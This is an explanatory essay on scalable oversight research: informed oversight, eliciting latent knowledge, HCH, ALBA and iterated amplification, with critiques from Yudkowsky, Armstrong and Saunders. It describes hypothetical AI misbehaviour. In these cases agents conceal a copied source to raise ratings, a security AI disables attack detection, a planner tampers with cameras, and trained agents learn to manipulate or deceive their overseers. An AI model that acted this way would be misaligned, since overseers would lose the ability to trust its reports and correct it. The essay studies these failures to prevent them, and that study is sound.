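Saunders's *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* also identifies a conflict between explaining honestly and getting a high rating. In the version it considers, the agent maximizes the overseer's rating plus a measure of how informative the explanation is, but an honest explanation can lower the rating. Suppose a copied novel is rated 0.9 if Arthur says nothing about its source and 0.1 if he names it, and a fully informative explanation adds 0.5. Naming the source then scores only 0.6 in total, so Arthur says nothing.

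Doubling the value of the report makes honesty worth 1.1, but it could also discourage original work. An original novel might be rated 0.7, with a report worth only 0.2 because there are no sources to reveal. Its total would be 0.9, so Arthur would do better by copying a book and admitting it.

Another participant in the discussion of Christiano's proposals imagined an agent that searches for plans serving a harmful aim, keeps only those that look good to the overseer when explained in the ordinary way, and presents the best one. Giving low ratings to confusing plans wouldn't stop it. Dai expected further training to favor agents that care more about looking good and less about the harmful aim. The other participant answered that reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee this in practice, because it may not find the best possible agent.

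Dai also saw a danger that full access to Arthur's knowledge wouldn't remove. Training might reinforce an unrelated line of thought that happens to trigger a flaw in Hugh's evaluations. Hugh could read all of Arthur's thoughts and find no plan to exploit the flaw, because Arthur wouldn't have one.

How to find out what an AI knows later became a research topic of its own. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) considers an AI that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show. A planner uses these predictions to look for actions whose results look good to people. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras so that the pictures show happy people whatever is really happening. The predictor may have information that would reveal the tampering, but people see only the predicted pictures. The problem is to make the predictor report such information.

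### How much do people miss?

Recent experiments suggest that overseers can miss many errors and wrongly object to a lot of correct work, even on fairly ordinary tasks. In the 2026 *EduPanel* test, for example, experts caught only 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct outputs.

Suppose Hugh is as accurate as those experts and reviews 1,000 of Arthur's proposals, of which 100 are bad. He rejects 44 of the bad ones and approves 56. He also rejects 90 of the 900 good ones. About two thirds of his rejections are therefore mistaken, and about 6.5% of the proposals he approves are still bad, compared with 10% of all the proposals.

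Hugh may not know when a task is beyond his understanding. In the 2026 programming study *Looks Fine to Me*, participants who missed a silent defect were often highly confident, and they had made generic checks that couldn't have found it. The novel example is similar, since a text search won't reveal copying if the copier has changed the words.

Both experiments used tasks that people can do without AI, so they don't measure how well people would judge a plan based on an entirely new concept. People would probably do worse at that, unless the AI could explain the concept. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to find than the errors an agent would make after long training on human approval.

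### When something works and nobody knows why

Wei Dai asked Christiano why Hugh couldn't simply give a low rating to any action he didn't understand. Arthur would then be no more capable than Hugh, but developers could improve Hugh later. Arthur could also explain his proposals to help Hugh judge them.

Christiano answered with the example of an action X that reliably has good results for reasons that are very hard to discover. He thought such regularities might be very important to how people act intelligently. If Hugh rejects whatever he can't understand, Arthur can't do X. A more capable Hugh might eventually work out why X is good, but by then a more capable Arthur would have found an action Y that is even harder to explain, so Hugh would never catch up.

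Dai then asked why Hugh couldn't approve X on the grounds that he had seen it work. Christiano replied that if people accept the argument "well it worked, didn't it?", the agent may again know something they don't, such as why the action only looked good.

His example was an AI that protects a computer system from attack. The owner rewards it whenever he sees no sign of an attack. The AI looks for actions that will lead him to conclude that nothing happened, and it finds one that disables his means of detecting attacks. The owner then sees a record with no attacks. If he approves the same action next time because of that record, he is rewarding results as he perceives them, which approval-direction was meant to avoid.

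Dai suggested that Hugh ask himself how much he would approve of the action if it had been his own idea. Hugh would sometimes overlook a bad consequence, but he would also do so when making his own decisions. Christiano didn't think the two cases were alike. People who make sophisticated decisions usually understand why those decisions work, unless they were lucky or used a very powerful search, and he considered such searches dangerous for the same reason. Training an agent is such a search. It adjusts the agent until its actions do well, and the agent learns facts about the world in the process. Hugh could study the same training data, but he might not learn as much from it.

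Part of the disagreement was a misunderstanding. Dai had assumed that Hugh would approve an action only if he could foresee its good consequences, as in Christiano's first post. Christiano said that he had been moving between two proposals. In the first, Hugh requires this foresight, so Arthur has no reason to use knowledge that Hugh lacks and loses out to AI systems that do use such knowledge. In the second, Hugh rewards whatever seems to have worked, so Arthur can compete but may become unsafe. Informed oversight was meant to avoid this choice.

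Christiano pointed out a weakness in the first option. "Things like X have worked before" is an important form of reasoning, and without it an overseer would have to reject a great deal. But if he uses it, he can be misled in the same way as the owner of the computer system, even if he always rates actions before seeing their results.

Dai was still confused by this, because people run the same risk without any AI. Somebody protecting a network might try several measures, happen on one that fools a faulty detector, and use it more and more because the detector reports no attacks. He also asked for an example of how insisting on foresight would make an agent uncompetitive. The exchange ended with both points unanswered. Move 37 is a plausible example, at least if Hugh has to rate moves quickly. Dai was right that people can make the same mistake as the AI, but a trained agent may try far more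 measures than a person would, and so be more likely to find one that fools the detector.

In another discussion, Christiano considered when a good record justifies trust. Suppose Hugh has checked 1,000 of Arthur's unexplained suggestions, and all of them were good. Arthur's suggestions might be good in general, or they might be good only where Hugh can check them. Hugh would see the same 1,000 successes either way, so they give him no reason to favor one explanation over the other. If he initially thought the first was nine times as likely as the second, he should still think so.

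Christiano thought that Hugh could reasonably rely on the first theory if it had been the more likely one to begin with. Dai objected that the second might keep a probability of almost 50%, which seemed unsafe in a scheme that depends on many such judgments. Even at 10%, the chance that ten independent sources of advice were all good in general would be only about 35%. Christiano questioned where the 50% came from. He also thought that bad advice in unchecked cases probably wouldn't be catastrophic unless its source was trying to cause harm, for instance by giving good advice to earn trust that it meant to exploit later. To rule that out, Hugh would have to know what was going on inside the source, because its record would look the same either way.

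## How did the search for a better overseer lead to amplification?

If Arthur's decisions can be no better than Hugh's judgment of them, one way to improve Arthur is to improve Hugh. On 21 December 2014, about three weeks after his first post on approval-directed agents, Christiano suggested that Arthur could help Hugh improve. A weak agent that thinks for a long time can oversee an agent slightly smarter than itself, which can then help to oversee one slightly smarter still. Christiano called this bootstrapping and expected it to continue until the available technology, rather than the overseer, limited the agent.

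For example, Hugh on his own would give a rating of 0.95 to the supplier email with the invented rival offer. Under bootstrapping, he can first ask Arthur whether the rival ever made such an offer. Arthur searches the correspondence and finds nothing, so Hugh rates the draft 0.05. Arthur's answer is also an action that Hugh can rate, and while rating it he can ask Arthur another question, such as whether the search included last year's emails.

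These consultations could go on forever, but they can be defined briefly. An action's rating is the one Hugh would give if Arthur asked him about the action instead of taking it, and Hugh may consult Arthur before answering. In practice, Arthur learns from the ratings that the real Hugh occasionally gives. At first Arthur is little help, so the ratings are about as good as those Hugh would give alone. As Arthur learns, his advice improves, which improves the ratings he learns from.

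### Humans consulting HCH

In January 2016, Christiano described an ideal version of this arrangement in *Humans Consulting HCH*. In it, Hugh has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. He can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Yudkowsky suggested the recursive name HCH, which stands for "humans consulting HCH". Christiano thought HCH was the best precise definition yet of a person's "enlightened judgment", although it had plenty of problems.

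His 2012 definition had relied on one virtual person who might reflect for centuries. In HCH, no copy of Hugh has to think for longer than, say, a day. The extra thinking comes from using many copies, so there is less risk that very long reflection will change someone's priorities.

One reader asked how the consultations ever end. If Hugh passes on every question unchanged, nobody works out an answer. The definition doesn't determine one either, because if Hugh always repeats what the machine tells him, the machine can answer "yes" or "no" and still match what Hugh would say. Another reader worried about an answer that brainwashes whoever reads it into repeating it. Christiano agreed that HCH can have several solutions when questions are circular, and that somebody would have to rule out the bad ones.

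A third reader suggested that Hugh answer the questions he can and split the others into smaller ones. For example, Hugh may not know how to prove a conjecture, but may see that it would follow from three simpler results, called lemmas. He gives each lemma to a copy of himself. A copy that can't prove its lemma splits it again, and eventually some copies receive lemmas they can prove directly. Each copy returns its proof to whoever gave it the lemma. Hugh can also send the chain of questions that led to the current one, so that a copy can notice when it is going in a circle. A copy can also report that it made no progress. The method may be wasteful, since different copies could prove the same lemma thousands of times.

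The number of copies grows quickly. If each copy asks b questions and there are d levels below the top, the total number of sessions is

1 + b + b² + … + bᵈ = (bᵈ⁺¹ − 1) / (b − 1)

With ten questions per copy and one day per session, the totals are:

| Levels below the top | Sessions | Total working time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 11 days |
| 2 | 111 | Nearly 4 months |
| 4 | 11,111 | About 30 years |
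| 9 | 1,111,111,111 | About 3 million years |

If every copy sends out all its questions at once and the copies below work in parallel, the tree with four levels below the top finishes in only about five days.

A reader asked Christiano what the largest of these trees, with ten levels, could achieve. Christiano guessed that it was roughly enough to go from knowing no calculus to discovering general relativity, at least if copies could also pass on "pointers" to information elsewhere in the tree. He said it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. The reader replied that one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus, and asked what the people in the tree would do all day.

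### ALBA's sequence of agents

Bootstrapping uses Arthur both as an adviser and as the agent whose behavior the ratings shape. This could trap the system in a bad pattern, in which Arthur's misleading advice causes Hugh to reward misleading advice. In February 2016, Christiano proposed ALBA, which trains a series of separate agents instead. Christiano (2017), in *Scalable AI control*, summarized the procedure:

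1. An expert trains a weak agent. The agent can imitate the expert, learn from the expert's feedback, or infer what the expert is trying to do.
2. The expert and the agent work together and think for longer, so that they reach better decisions.
3. The pair takes over the expert's role and trains a new agent, and the process repeats.

In ALBA, the new agent learns to earn the approval of the pair. Training makes the agent fast, but it can't make the agent better than both its overseer and the learning algorithm. Training alone would therefore produce weaker and weaker agents. Amplification makes up for this by giving Hugh, for example, an hour to decide and thousands of chances to consult the current agent. The resulting decisions should be better but are far too slow for everyday use, so the next round of training teaches a fast agent to make similar decisions.

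Christiano wanted developers to be able to take whatever AI worked best and make an aligned version that was nearly as efficient. Otherwise, they would have a reason to skimp on alignment. In 2017, he gave an example of acceptable overhead. If careful training adds 10%, and the overseer reviews one action in 10,000, with each review using 1,000 times the resources of an action, the total overhead is 10% + 0.01% × 1,000 = 20%. Training the earlier agents also takes time, but if each takes a fifth as long as the next, they add only 1/5 + 1/25 + 1/125 + … = 25% to the last agent's training time.

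He also considered training one agent continuously and using it to help calculate its own rewards. This would be closer to how engineers normally train AI systems, but it would bring back the danger of self-rewarding advice. To avoid that, Hugh could sometimes judge without help or consult an older version of the agent.

In his 2017 slides, Christiano listed several unsolved problems: making learning reliable, making it work with few labeled examples, and ensuring that the human and agent together outperform the agent alone while remaining aligned. He still thought there was a very good chance, "perhaps as high as 50%", that the basic strategy could eventually produce safe agents as capable as the best ones trained by model-free reinforcement learning, which uses no explicit model of the world.

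In *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda*, Jessica Taylor noted that ALBA had no equivalent for AI systems whose power comes from search or logic, so a rival that used those methods could do things ALBA couldn't. Christiano replied that an AI built entirely from learning was the single most likely possibility, though not a particularly likely one. He thought he could add search to ALBA fairly easily if he could solve a security problem that ALBA had to solve anyway.

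### The amplification and distillation loop

By 2018, Christiano and others were calling the general scheme iterated distillation and amplification, or just iterated amplification. In the introduction to his series *Iterated Amplification*, Christiano treats it as an outline that designers can fill in with different algorithms. If H is Hugh and A[n] is the agent after round n, the loop is

A[n+1] = Distill(Amplify(H, A[n]))

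| Step | What enters | What leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Amplify | Hugh, many copies of A[n], and plenty of time | A slow overseer that should make better decisions than A[n] |
| Distill | The slow overseer's answers or ratings | A[n+1], a fast agent trained on them |

The agent needs some ability before it can help. Suppose Hugh first trains A[0] to imitate him as a personal assistant. A[0] is no better than Hugh, but it is faster and many copies can run at once. Hugh has one copy schedule a client's meetings, another handle the lunch order, and another handle the budget. He then combines the results into a plan he couldn't have made alone in the same time. A[1] learns to produce such plans directly, and Hugh uses copies of A[1] in the next round.

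Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, built a version that answers questions. Four processes run at the same time:

1. H takes a question and asks the agent a smaller one that would help. H repeats this a fixed number of times, then gives a final answer. The system records each of H's decisions.
2. A second model, H′, learns to predict which smaller questions H asks and how H combines the answers.
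3. H′ takes H's place and answers many more questions with the agent's help.
4. The agent trains on those questions and answers until it can produce the answers by itself.

H′ spares the person most of the work. It should need relatively few examples, because it only has to learn how to split questions and combine answers.

At first the agent answers at random, so H gets no useful help and can answer only easy questions. Once the agent has learned those answers, H can split slightly harder questions into easy ones. The agent learns the new answers too, and can gradually handle a wider range of questions. The finished agent doesn't have to split questions. It may have learned a completely different way of reaching the same answers, which can make it more efficient but means H's steps don't explain how it thinks.

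The game-playing program AlphaZero learns in a similar way, by training its network on the results of its slower search. In AlphaZero's case the rules of the game determine who won, but iterated amplification has no outside measure of a good answer. The agent has to learn what counts as good from the way H uses the smaller answers.

Christiano and colleagues point out that the teamwork can be very inefficient, as long as a team of agents does better than one agent. They give the example of ten agents who together perform 10% better than one. If one agent scores 100 on a test, the team scores 110. But the gain from amplification has to be larger than the loss from training the new agent (distillation). If training loses 4% of the team's score, the new agent scores 105.6, and at that rate the score doubles in about 13 rounds. If training loses 10%, the new agent scores 99, which is worse than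 the old one.

### Splitting up a question about public transit

Christiano and colleagues use the example of a city choosing between two designs for a public transit system. Developers could train an AI to imitate people's opinions about such designs, but these may be far from the best possible judgments. They could instead train it on how well real systems turned out, but each new result would take about ten years to arrive. Under amplification, Hugh splits the question into parts, and copies of the agent work on them. Shortened, the split looks like this:

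- Which design is more useful?
  - Which routes and groups of people does each design serve well or badly?
  - How many people will use it, and can it carry them all?
  - How often will it be late or out of service?
- Which design costs less?
  - What will construction cost?
    - What did similar projects cost?
    - How does this project differ from them?
  - What will maintenance cost?
  - How much will the work disrupt the city?
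  - How should the city weigh costs now against costs later?
- What could go wrong with each design?

Suppose design A is a ten-kilometer line. One copy finds that similar lines cost $50 million per kilometer, and another finds that design A needs a bridge costing an extra $30 million. The copy responsible for construction costs calculates a total of 10 × $50 million + $30 million = $530 million. Other copies find that design B would cost $480 million and serve 8,000 fewer passengers a day. Hugh has to decide whether serving the extra 8,000 passengers is worth $50 million. That is partly a value judgment, and the hope is that the agent will learn how Hugh makes such judgments while it learns to estimate costs.

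No copy needs to understand the whole project. For example, the copy that looks up past construction costs doesn't need to know that the city is choosing between two designs. But if Hugh forgets to ask about flooding and no copy raises it, the final answer will ignore flooding, however good the other answers are.

### Why every later agent might be aligned

The case for the loop's safety is an argument by induction:

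1. A[0] is aligned.
2. If A[n] is aligned, then Hugh and his copies of A[n] together are aligned.
3. If an overseer is aligned, then the agent trained on its answers or ratings is aligned.
4. Therefore A[1], A[2] and every later agent are aligned.

The conclusion follows from the first three statements, but all three are assumptions. In the discussion below Taylor's post, Christiano wrote that an "aligned" AI only has to be competent and help people stay in control while they reflect on their values. It doesn't have to share the values they would reach.

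The first assumption is the easiest to make plausible, because A[0] only has to learn ordinary tasks from Hugh. The second relies on the hope that if every copy behaves like a well-meaning assistant, their combined work will serve Hugh too. That may not hold, because a group can make decisions that none of its members would have made alone. The third requires training to pass on the overseer's good intentions as well as its skills, even in situations the training didn't cover. Christiano considered this kind of reliability the largest technical uncertainty in his scheme.

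In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) considers having the amplified overseer check each new agent for deception. The overseer could examine the agent's internal workings and look for inputs that make it misbehave. Because the overseer includes the previous agent, it is at least as capable as whatever the new agent was trained to copy. But the new agent might still turn out more capable than what it was trained to copy, or deception might be easier to hide than to find.

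Even rare failures could accumulate. If each round has a 99% chance of preserving alignment, the chance that 50 rounds all preserve it is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. Christiano acknowledged that the risk could grow with each round and that no one had formalized the argument. One possible solution was to make amplification reduce the chance of failure as well as increase the agent's ability.

The argument also doesn't show how capable the agents will become. They can keep improving only if amplification can get them past every level of ability where they might get stuck. This requires that at least some people can solve very hard problems by splitting them up, given enough time and assistants as capable as themselves.

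### Copying the overseer or earning its approval

Distillation can teach two different things. In imitative amplification, the new agent learns to give the answer that Hugh and his assistants would give. In approval-based amplification, it learns to give the answer they would rate most highly. For a question q, imitation training minimizes the difference between the agent's answer and the amplified overseer's answer, while approval training maximizes

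R(q, A[n+1](q))

where R is the amplified overseer's rating and A[n+1](q) is the new agent's answer. In the transit example, an imitative agent would write the report that Hugh and his assistants would have written. An approval-based agent would write whichever report they would like best after studying it.

Hubinger argues that imitation is easier to reason about than approval-based training. A perfect imitator, trained without limit, would become HCH, a large tree of people. Designers can choose those people and give them instructions, such as not to run programs they don't understand. Perfect approval-based training would lead to a more complicated tree, in which people alternate with AI models that each try to win the approval of the people and models below. To trust it, a designer would have to know how all those models behave, including whether they exploit mistakes in the ratings.

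On the other hand, ideas are often easier to judge than to devise, so an approval-based agent can suggest some that no person would have had. Hugh's ratings may also teach it more efficiently than examples would. It might learn to give Hugh better information, which would make him a better overseer in the next round. But it might also learn to give him bad ideas that sound convincing. Hubinger thinks people would soon notice this if the ideas failed quickly. If the ideas took years to fail, approval-based training could look much better than it was.

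As a compromise, Hugh could write his own answer first and then rate how close the agent's answer comes to it. In principle, this leads back to HCH. Hubinger doubted that it would work in practice, because Hugh still sees the agent's answer, which could influence how he judges the difference.

### When the agent can't copy its overseer

Imitation can work badly when the agent lacks some of the overseer's abilities. Christiano's *Against mimicry* gives the example of a person teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and otherwise knocks the blocks over. The robot can also stack the blocks, but it needs ten seconds, and it can knock them over just as the person does.

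If the robot tries to match the person's behavior as often as possible, its best strategy is to fail every time. The person fails in 5% of trials but never takes ten seconds to stack the blocks. A person rating the robot's attempts might give slow stacking 0.9 and a collapse 0, so approval-based training would teach the robot to stack.

This problem is likely to get worse as amplification continues, because Hugh's team improves with every round while the network that copies it has limited capacity. If the team answers the transit question with a long, careful analysis, a network too small to reproduce the reasoning might learn to write a long report with the same headings and tone but the wrong figures. Approval-based training could instead reward a short, correct answer that the team would never have written itself.

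One reader suggested measuring how different two behaviors are, so that slow stacking would count as close to fast stacking. That could help the robot, but written answers have no similarly good measure. Wei Dai suggested that the overseer simplify its answers, as a teacher does for a child. The overseer could make the lessons harder until the agent stopped learning well, then go back and try another approach. This might keep imitation useful for longer, but the agent would still learn only the simplified answers.

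In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano says that approval suits a weak agent that is unlikely to fool its overseer, while imitation suits a very powerful one that can copy people successfully. Real AI systems are likely to be powerful in some respects and weaker than people in others, so he wanted a method that combined the advantages of both methods.

The difference between the two methods also depends on what Hugh does. Saunders (2019) argued in *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework* that with unlimited computing power, the two methods could lead to the same answer. Hugh's team might answer a question by searching through every possible answer and picking the one it rates highest. An agent that imitated the team would then give the same answer, even if the rating was mistaken. Dai replied that if Hugh limited the search to keep it safe, a good imitator should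 copy the limited search. Saunders agreed that designers could try this, but thought it might be hard to limit the search without making the system less capable.

Dai also worried that approval-based training would find mistakes in the ratings, much as Carey had warned about any wide search for the top rating. The agent tries many answers, and once one fools the overseer, further training makes that answer more common. Saunders hoped that the overseer could spend more effort checking each answer as the number of attempts grew, or could reject many good answers to avoid accepting a harmful one, but he had not shown that either would work.

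Saunders was most optimistic about systems that use both methods, depending on the task. An agent could learn faster by imitation when people provide good examples to start from, and by reinforcement learning from approval when the examples are poor or hard to reproduce. Christiano commented that he usually had reinforcement learning in mind for the distillation step when he described the scheme. An agent trained this way has the same aim as Arthur, but its overseer is Hugh together with a team of AI assistants. Christiano expected that Hugh alone wouldn't be able to understand what such an agent was doing.

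## Does amplification escape the overseer's limits?

Amplification works only if Hugh and his copies of the agent can together figure out things that none of them could alone, and if what they produce together still serves Hugh. Critics have doubted both, and researchers have so far tested only parts of the scheme.

### Well-meaning parts and the whole

Yudkowsky wrote the most detailed objections in March 2018. They appear with Christiano's replies in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

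In Christiano's tree of one-day sessions, nobody has to know what the team as a whole is doing. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. In it, a man who knows no Chinese follows written rules for handling Chinese symbols, and the room as a whole gives sensible answers in Chinese. If somebody asks the room what it would like to eat, the man's tastes don't affect the reply. Kind people could likewise carry out a computer program by hand without their kindness affecting what it did. Letting them break the rules wouldn't help, because they wouldn't know when to break them.

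Yudkowsky's test case was Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that relies on advanced calculus. Suppose each member of a team knows arithmetic and can just about learn algebra in a day. Yudkowsky couldn't see how such a team would invent the method, unless its members were blindly running some larger program that did the thinking. In that case, the aims that mattered would be the program's rather than the members'. If the program searched for whatever won the members' approval, he expected it to find ways of manipulating them.

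Christiano replied that he had never argued that a system is aligned because its parts are. In his view, an AI becomes misaligned only when some process inside it optimizes for the wrong thing. His plan was to start with weak agents that contain no such process, combine them in ways that add ability without introducing one, and repeat. He agreed that well-meaning agents can together carry out harmful optimization, and that amplification fails if they do. He and Yudkowsky still disagreed about whether hard thinking can be split into pieces without relying mainly on blind search. Christiano wanted to settle this by finding simple tasks on which they made different predictions, then running the experiment.

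In his reply, he states what has to be true of the team but doesn't explain how Hugh could check it. In the transit example, the copy that looks up old construction costs can't tell whether the whole project is going wrong. Hugh has to notice any such problem from the answers he receives.

### Imperfect copies and the first agent

Yudkowsky liked one part of the scheme because it could avoid what he calls the "X-and-only-X" problem. A developer can easily test whether a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but it is much harder to test that the program does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send out mobile-phone signals. If training could produce an exact copy of a decent person, the copy would be just as decent, so it wouldn't add a hidden transmitter if the person wouldn't.

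The safety of an inexact copy depends on how it differs from the original. Yudkowsky thought he could mostly trust a copy of Christiano that was five IQ points duller, if everyone knew for certain that this was the only difference. But if we know only that human testers can't distinguish the copy from a person, it may do anything the testers can't detect.

Christiano agreed that he couldn't rely on perfect copies. He hoped that a smarter overseer could use informed oversight to catch anything extra hidden in the copies, and that a separate search could find situations in which the agent was likely to do harm. He wrote that if either turned out to be impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed. Amplification therefore can't replace informed oversight, because the smarter overseer it supplies still has to find out what the agent knows.

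Yudkowsky also argued that copying someone exactly is harder than outdoing them. For example, it would be easier to build a program that beats Shusaku, a great Go player of the past, than one whose games scholars couldn't tell from his. An AI that can copy people faithfully is therefore probably already smarter than they are, and developers would have to trust it before amplification began. In his view, the scheme couldn't produce a powerful aligned AI "unless you already have an aligned superintelligence".

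Christiano had once suggested training a million varied predictors, in the hope that at least one was honest, and checking them against a real person wherever they disagreed. Yudkowsky worked out how many checks this might take. If a dishonest predictor gives a harmful message a one-in-a-million chance and an honest one gives it none, each check lowers the dishonest predictor's odds by only a millionth. It takes a million checks to reduce those odds by a factor of about 2.7, and seven million to reduce them by a factor of 1,000, and each check requires a person to think for a day. Christiano guessed that a better test would need only a few checks per bad predictor. But he agreed that running a million predictors would be far too slow, and he had become pessimistic about the idea for other reasons.

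Christiano's main answer was that the first agent could be much less capable than a person. It would make many mistakes, but these would make it incompetent rather than hostile. Its successors would improve gradually, so the smartest trusted agent would never be far behind the one in training. Yudkowsky doubted that any number of people with an IQ of 90, each working for one day, would ever invent the wheel. The first agent has to be weak enough to be safe and strong enough to be useful. Language models have since shown that an AI can imitate human writing well enough to be useful without copying anybody exactly. This supports Christiano's view of the starting point, but it doesn't show that an AI that imitates people also acquires their good intentions.

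### Aligned up to what ability?

The inductive argument for amplification assumes that each agent can pass its alignment on to a more capable one. Stuart Armstrong objected that "aligned" has no clear meaning apart from a level of capability. A spam filter may serve its user well, but only because it has no power over who can send messages.

In his main example, an unimaginative person trains an agent on a standard of human happiness that works in ordinary circumstances. Each agent trains a more capable one and confirms that it follows the same standard. Eventually one agent is powerful enough to reshape the world, and it creates circumstances where the standard gives terrible results. A check for changes in the goal would have found nothing, because each agent kept its predecessor's goal.

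Christiano answered that by "aligned" he meant an agent that is trying its best to do what people want. An agent that knowingly adopts a standard at odds with human interests isn't aligned in this sense. Armstrong thought this just moved the difficulty, because somebody still has to establish what people want in strange circumstances. Christiano replied that he didn't know what Armstrong wanted even in ordinary circumstances, but could still try to help him get it, and could do the same for an alien.

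Christiano and Armstrong came closest to agreeing about unfamiliar situations. Christiano conceded that an agent that tries to help in familiar situations might behave catastrophically in unfamiliar ones, and Armstrong said this probably summed up his objection. Christiano saw this as a general problem of making machine learning reliable, which researchers could work on separately. He may be right, but the induction still depends on solving it, because every round creates an agent that can bring about situations its predecessor never met.

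Armstrong also described how the loop might produce manipulation that nobody intended. Suppose Hugh gives several copies of the agent the same problem and stops as soon as one of them offers a plan he likes. The next agent learns from this process, so training favors whatever wins Hugh's approval fastest. After a few rounds, the agents may be very good at persuading him, and because he also relies on their summaries, he has little chance of noticing. A well-meaning human on the team could cause similar trouble, for example by slanting a report because he doesn't trust his superiors to decide well. Armstrong thought designers could easily patch both problems, but he worried more about problems nobody had thought of.

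### How much should each overseer see?

If some inputs can manipulate an overseer, designers can limit what he sees. Saunders (2018), in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, distinguished two kinds of overseer that readers of Christiano's posts tended to confuse. A high-bandwidth overseer has between 15 minutes and a day to read as much as he can of a question and the answers to its parts. A low-bandwidth overseer sees only tiny pieces and passes everything else to other copies of himself without looking at it.

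Christiano guessed that an overseer would probably be safe if limited to 10⁸ possible inputs, and probably unsafe with 10³⁰. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, 10⁸ inputs are enough for every two-word phrase (10,000² = 10⁸), and 10³⁰ are enough for phrases of about seven words.

Limiting the inputs each copy can receive is meant to prevent attacks, such as a misleading philosophical argument or a blackmail threat that turns one copy against the system. Suppose each session independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of meeting such an input and falling for it. In a tree of 11,111 sessions, the probability that at least one copy falls for an attack is 1 − 0.9999¹¹¹¹¹, or about 67%. That copy can then pass the attack on to others. With a limited set of inputs, designers can hope to verify that none is dangerous.

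But limiting overseers to small inputs also removes much of the reason for having a person in the system. Someone who reads a whole email notices at once if it is rude, while an overseer who sees two words at a time needs explicit rules for recognizing rudeness from small pieces. Saunders pointed out that designers could write down the overseer's response to every possible input and replace the overseer with the resulting table. Anyone who doubts that a team of lookup tables could do a task should therefore doubt that a team of low-bandwidth overseers could do it.

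The rules also have to be safe. Hugh might split "What does the user want me to do?" into "What are the user's values?" and "Which action is best by those values?" This sensible-looking split produces an action optimized for an approximate model of the user, and act-based agents were meant to avoid that kind of goal-seeking.

Christiano thought that overseers who see only very small pieces of a problem could still accomplish a lot. He had played a game in which two people argue about a picture that the judge can't see. One says that it shows a cat because it has pointed ears, then defends the claim about the ears by saying that two lines meet at an angle of 60 degrees, and so on down to a single pixel, which the judge may look at. After three rounds, he believed that the honest player could win quite easily. He admitted that low-bandwidth overseers would do worse at tasks such as translation,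 and suggested that they learn to use help from human translators safely.

In 2018 Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed, and *Prize for probable problems* gives the results. Wei Dai received $5,000 for a discussion of how hard it is to learn corrigibility in small pieces, and Saunders received $2,000 for explaining the two kinds of overseer. The remaining $3,000 went to a reader who argued that limiting what each copy sees protects that copy but may not protect the system. Simple parts can often run any program when combined in the right way, so an attacker might supply an input that makes the whole tree carry out a program of his choosing without corrupting a single copy. Saunders added that copies that see very little may also be worse at noticing such an attack.

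Christiano's own list of possible dealbreakers included thinking that is too large to learn safely from a person but can't be split up safely. Creative insight may be an example. One reader pointed out that people sometimes think of a solution after months of work but can't observe the mental steps that produced it, which would make those steps hard to divide among copies.

### How mistakes add up

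Ordinary mistakes also multiply as the tree grows. If each copy asks ten questions, a tree with two levels below the top has 111 sessions. Suppose each session has a 1% chance of containing a mistake, the mistakes are independent, and nobody checks the work. The probability that all 111 sessions are free of mistakes is 0.99¹¹¹, or about 33%. With four levels below the top, it is practically zero. Even if the chance of a mistake is 0.1% per session, the larger tree is free of mistakes only about once in 67,000 attempts.

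Many of these mistakes would do little harm. If a copy reports that the bridge on the new transit line costs $31 million instead of $30 million, Hugh will probably choose the same design. But if a copy near the top asks the wrong question, all the work below it may be useless.

Checking helps a lot when mistakes are independent. Suppose three copies answer every question, and the system takes an answer that at least two give. A wrong answer can win only if two copies make a mistake in the same session, which happens about 0.03% of the time. The probability that all 111 answers are sound rises to about 97%, with three times the work.

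Copies of one agent, however, have had the same training and may all make the same mistake. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a question is of a kind that every copy gets wrong. All three copies then agree on the wrong answer, so voting changes nothing:

| 1% of questions go wrong | One copy per question | Majority of three copies |
|---|---|---|
| Each copy makes its own mistakes | 33% | 97% |
| All copies make the same mistakes | 33% | 33% |

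The percentages are the chances that all 111 answers are sound. Using 300 copies instead of three wouldn't improve the last figure, and their unanimous answer might make Hugh overconfident. Shared mistakes also tend to occur together. If the copies have learned from Hugh to overlook floods, every plan for a line beside a river will leave out flooding.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested whether groups of judges do better than one. In these debates, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides which is right. When groups of people judged, a weighted vote raised accuracy from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. With groups of AI judges, neither voting nor discussion made a significant difference, and adding more judges didn't help.

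In discussions between copies of the same model, judges in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. The opposite was true in groups of different models. This fits the idea that copies share blind spots, although Carro and colleagues didn't measure how often the judges made the same mistakes. A designer could reduce the problem by mixing different models, but would then have to trust several agents, whereas the argument for amplification starts from trust in only one.

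### Can the loop go beyond what people know?

Byrnes thinks amplification will reach the limit of its ability long before it produces a superintelligence. He writes in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* that he doesn't expect such systems to contribute much to the danger from superintelligent AI or to solving it. He gives part of his reasoning in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026).

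After engineers train a network to imitate people, they freeze its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. A person who studies a subject for months changes her brain as she learns. To imitate her, the frozen network would have to reproduce the effect of all that learning using only temporary calculations and the text it is given.

Byrnes imagines training a language model on data with all linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, removed, then putting textbooks on the subject in its input. He predicts that the model couldn't answer hard questions that go beyond the books. It produces text one token at a time, and each token comes from a single pass through a fixed number of layers. Understanding eigenvectors requires first understanding matrix multiplication, and he thinks there are too many such steps to fit into one pass. The model can write notes to itself, but it has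 to read them with the same frozen weights, so he expects them to be as unintelligible to it as the textbooks. A human student's notes are useful to her because her brain has changed since she began studying.

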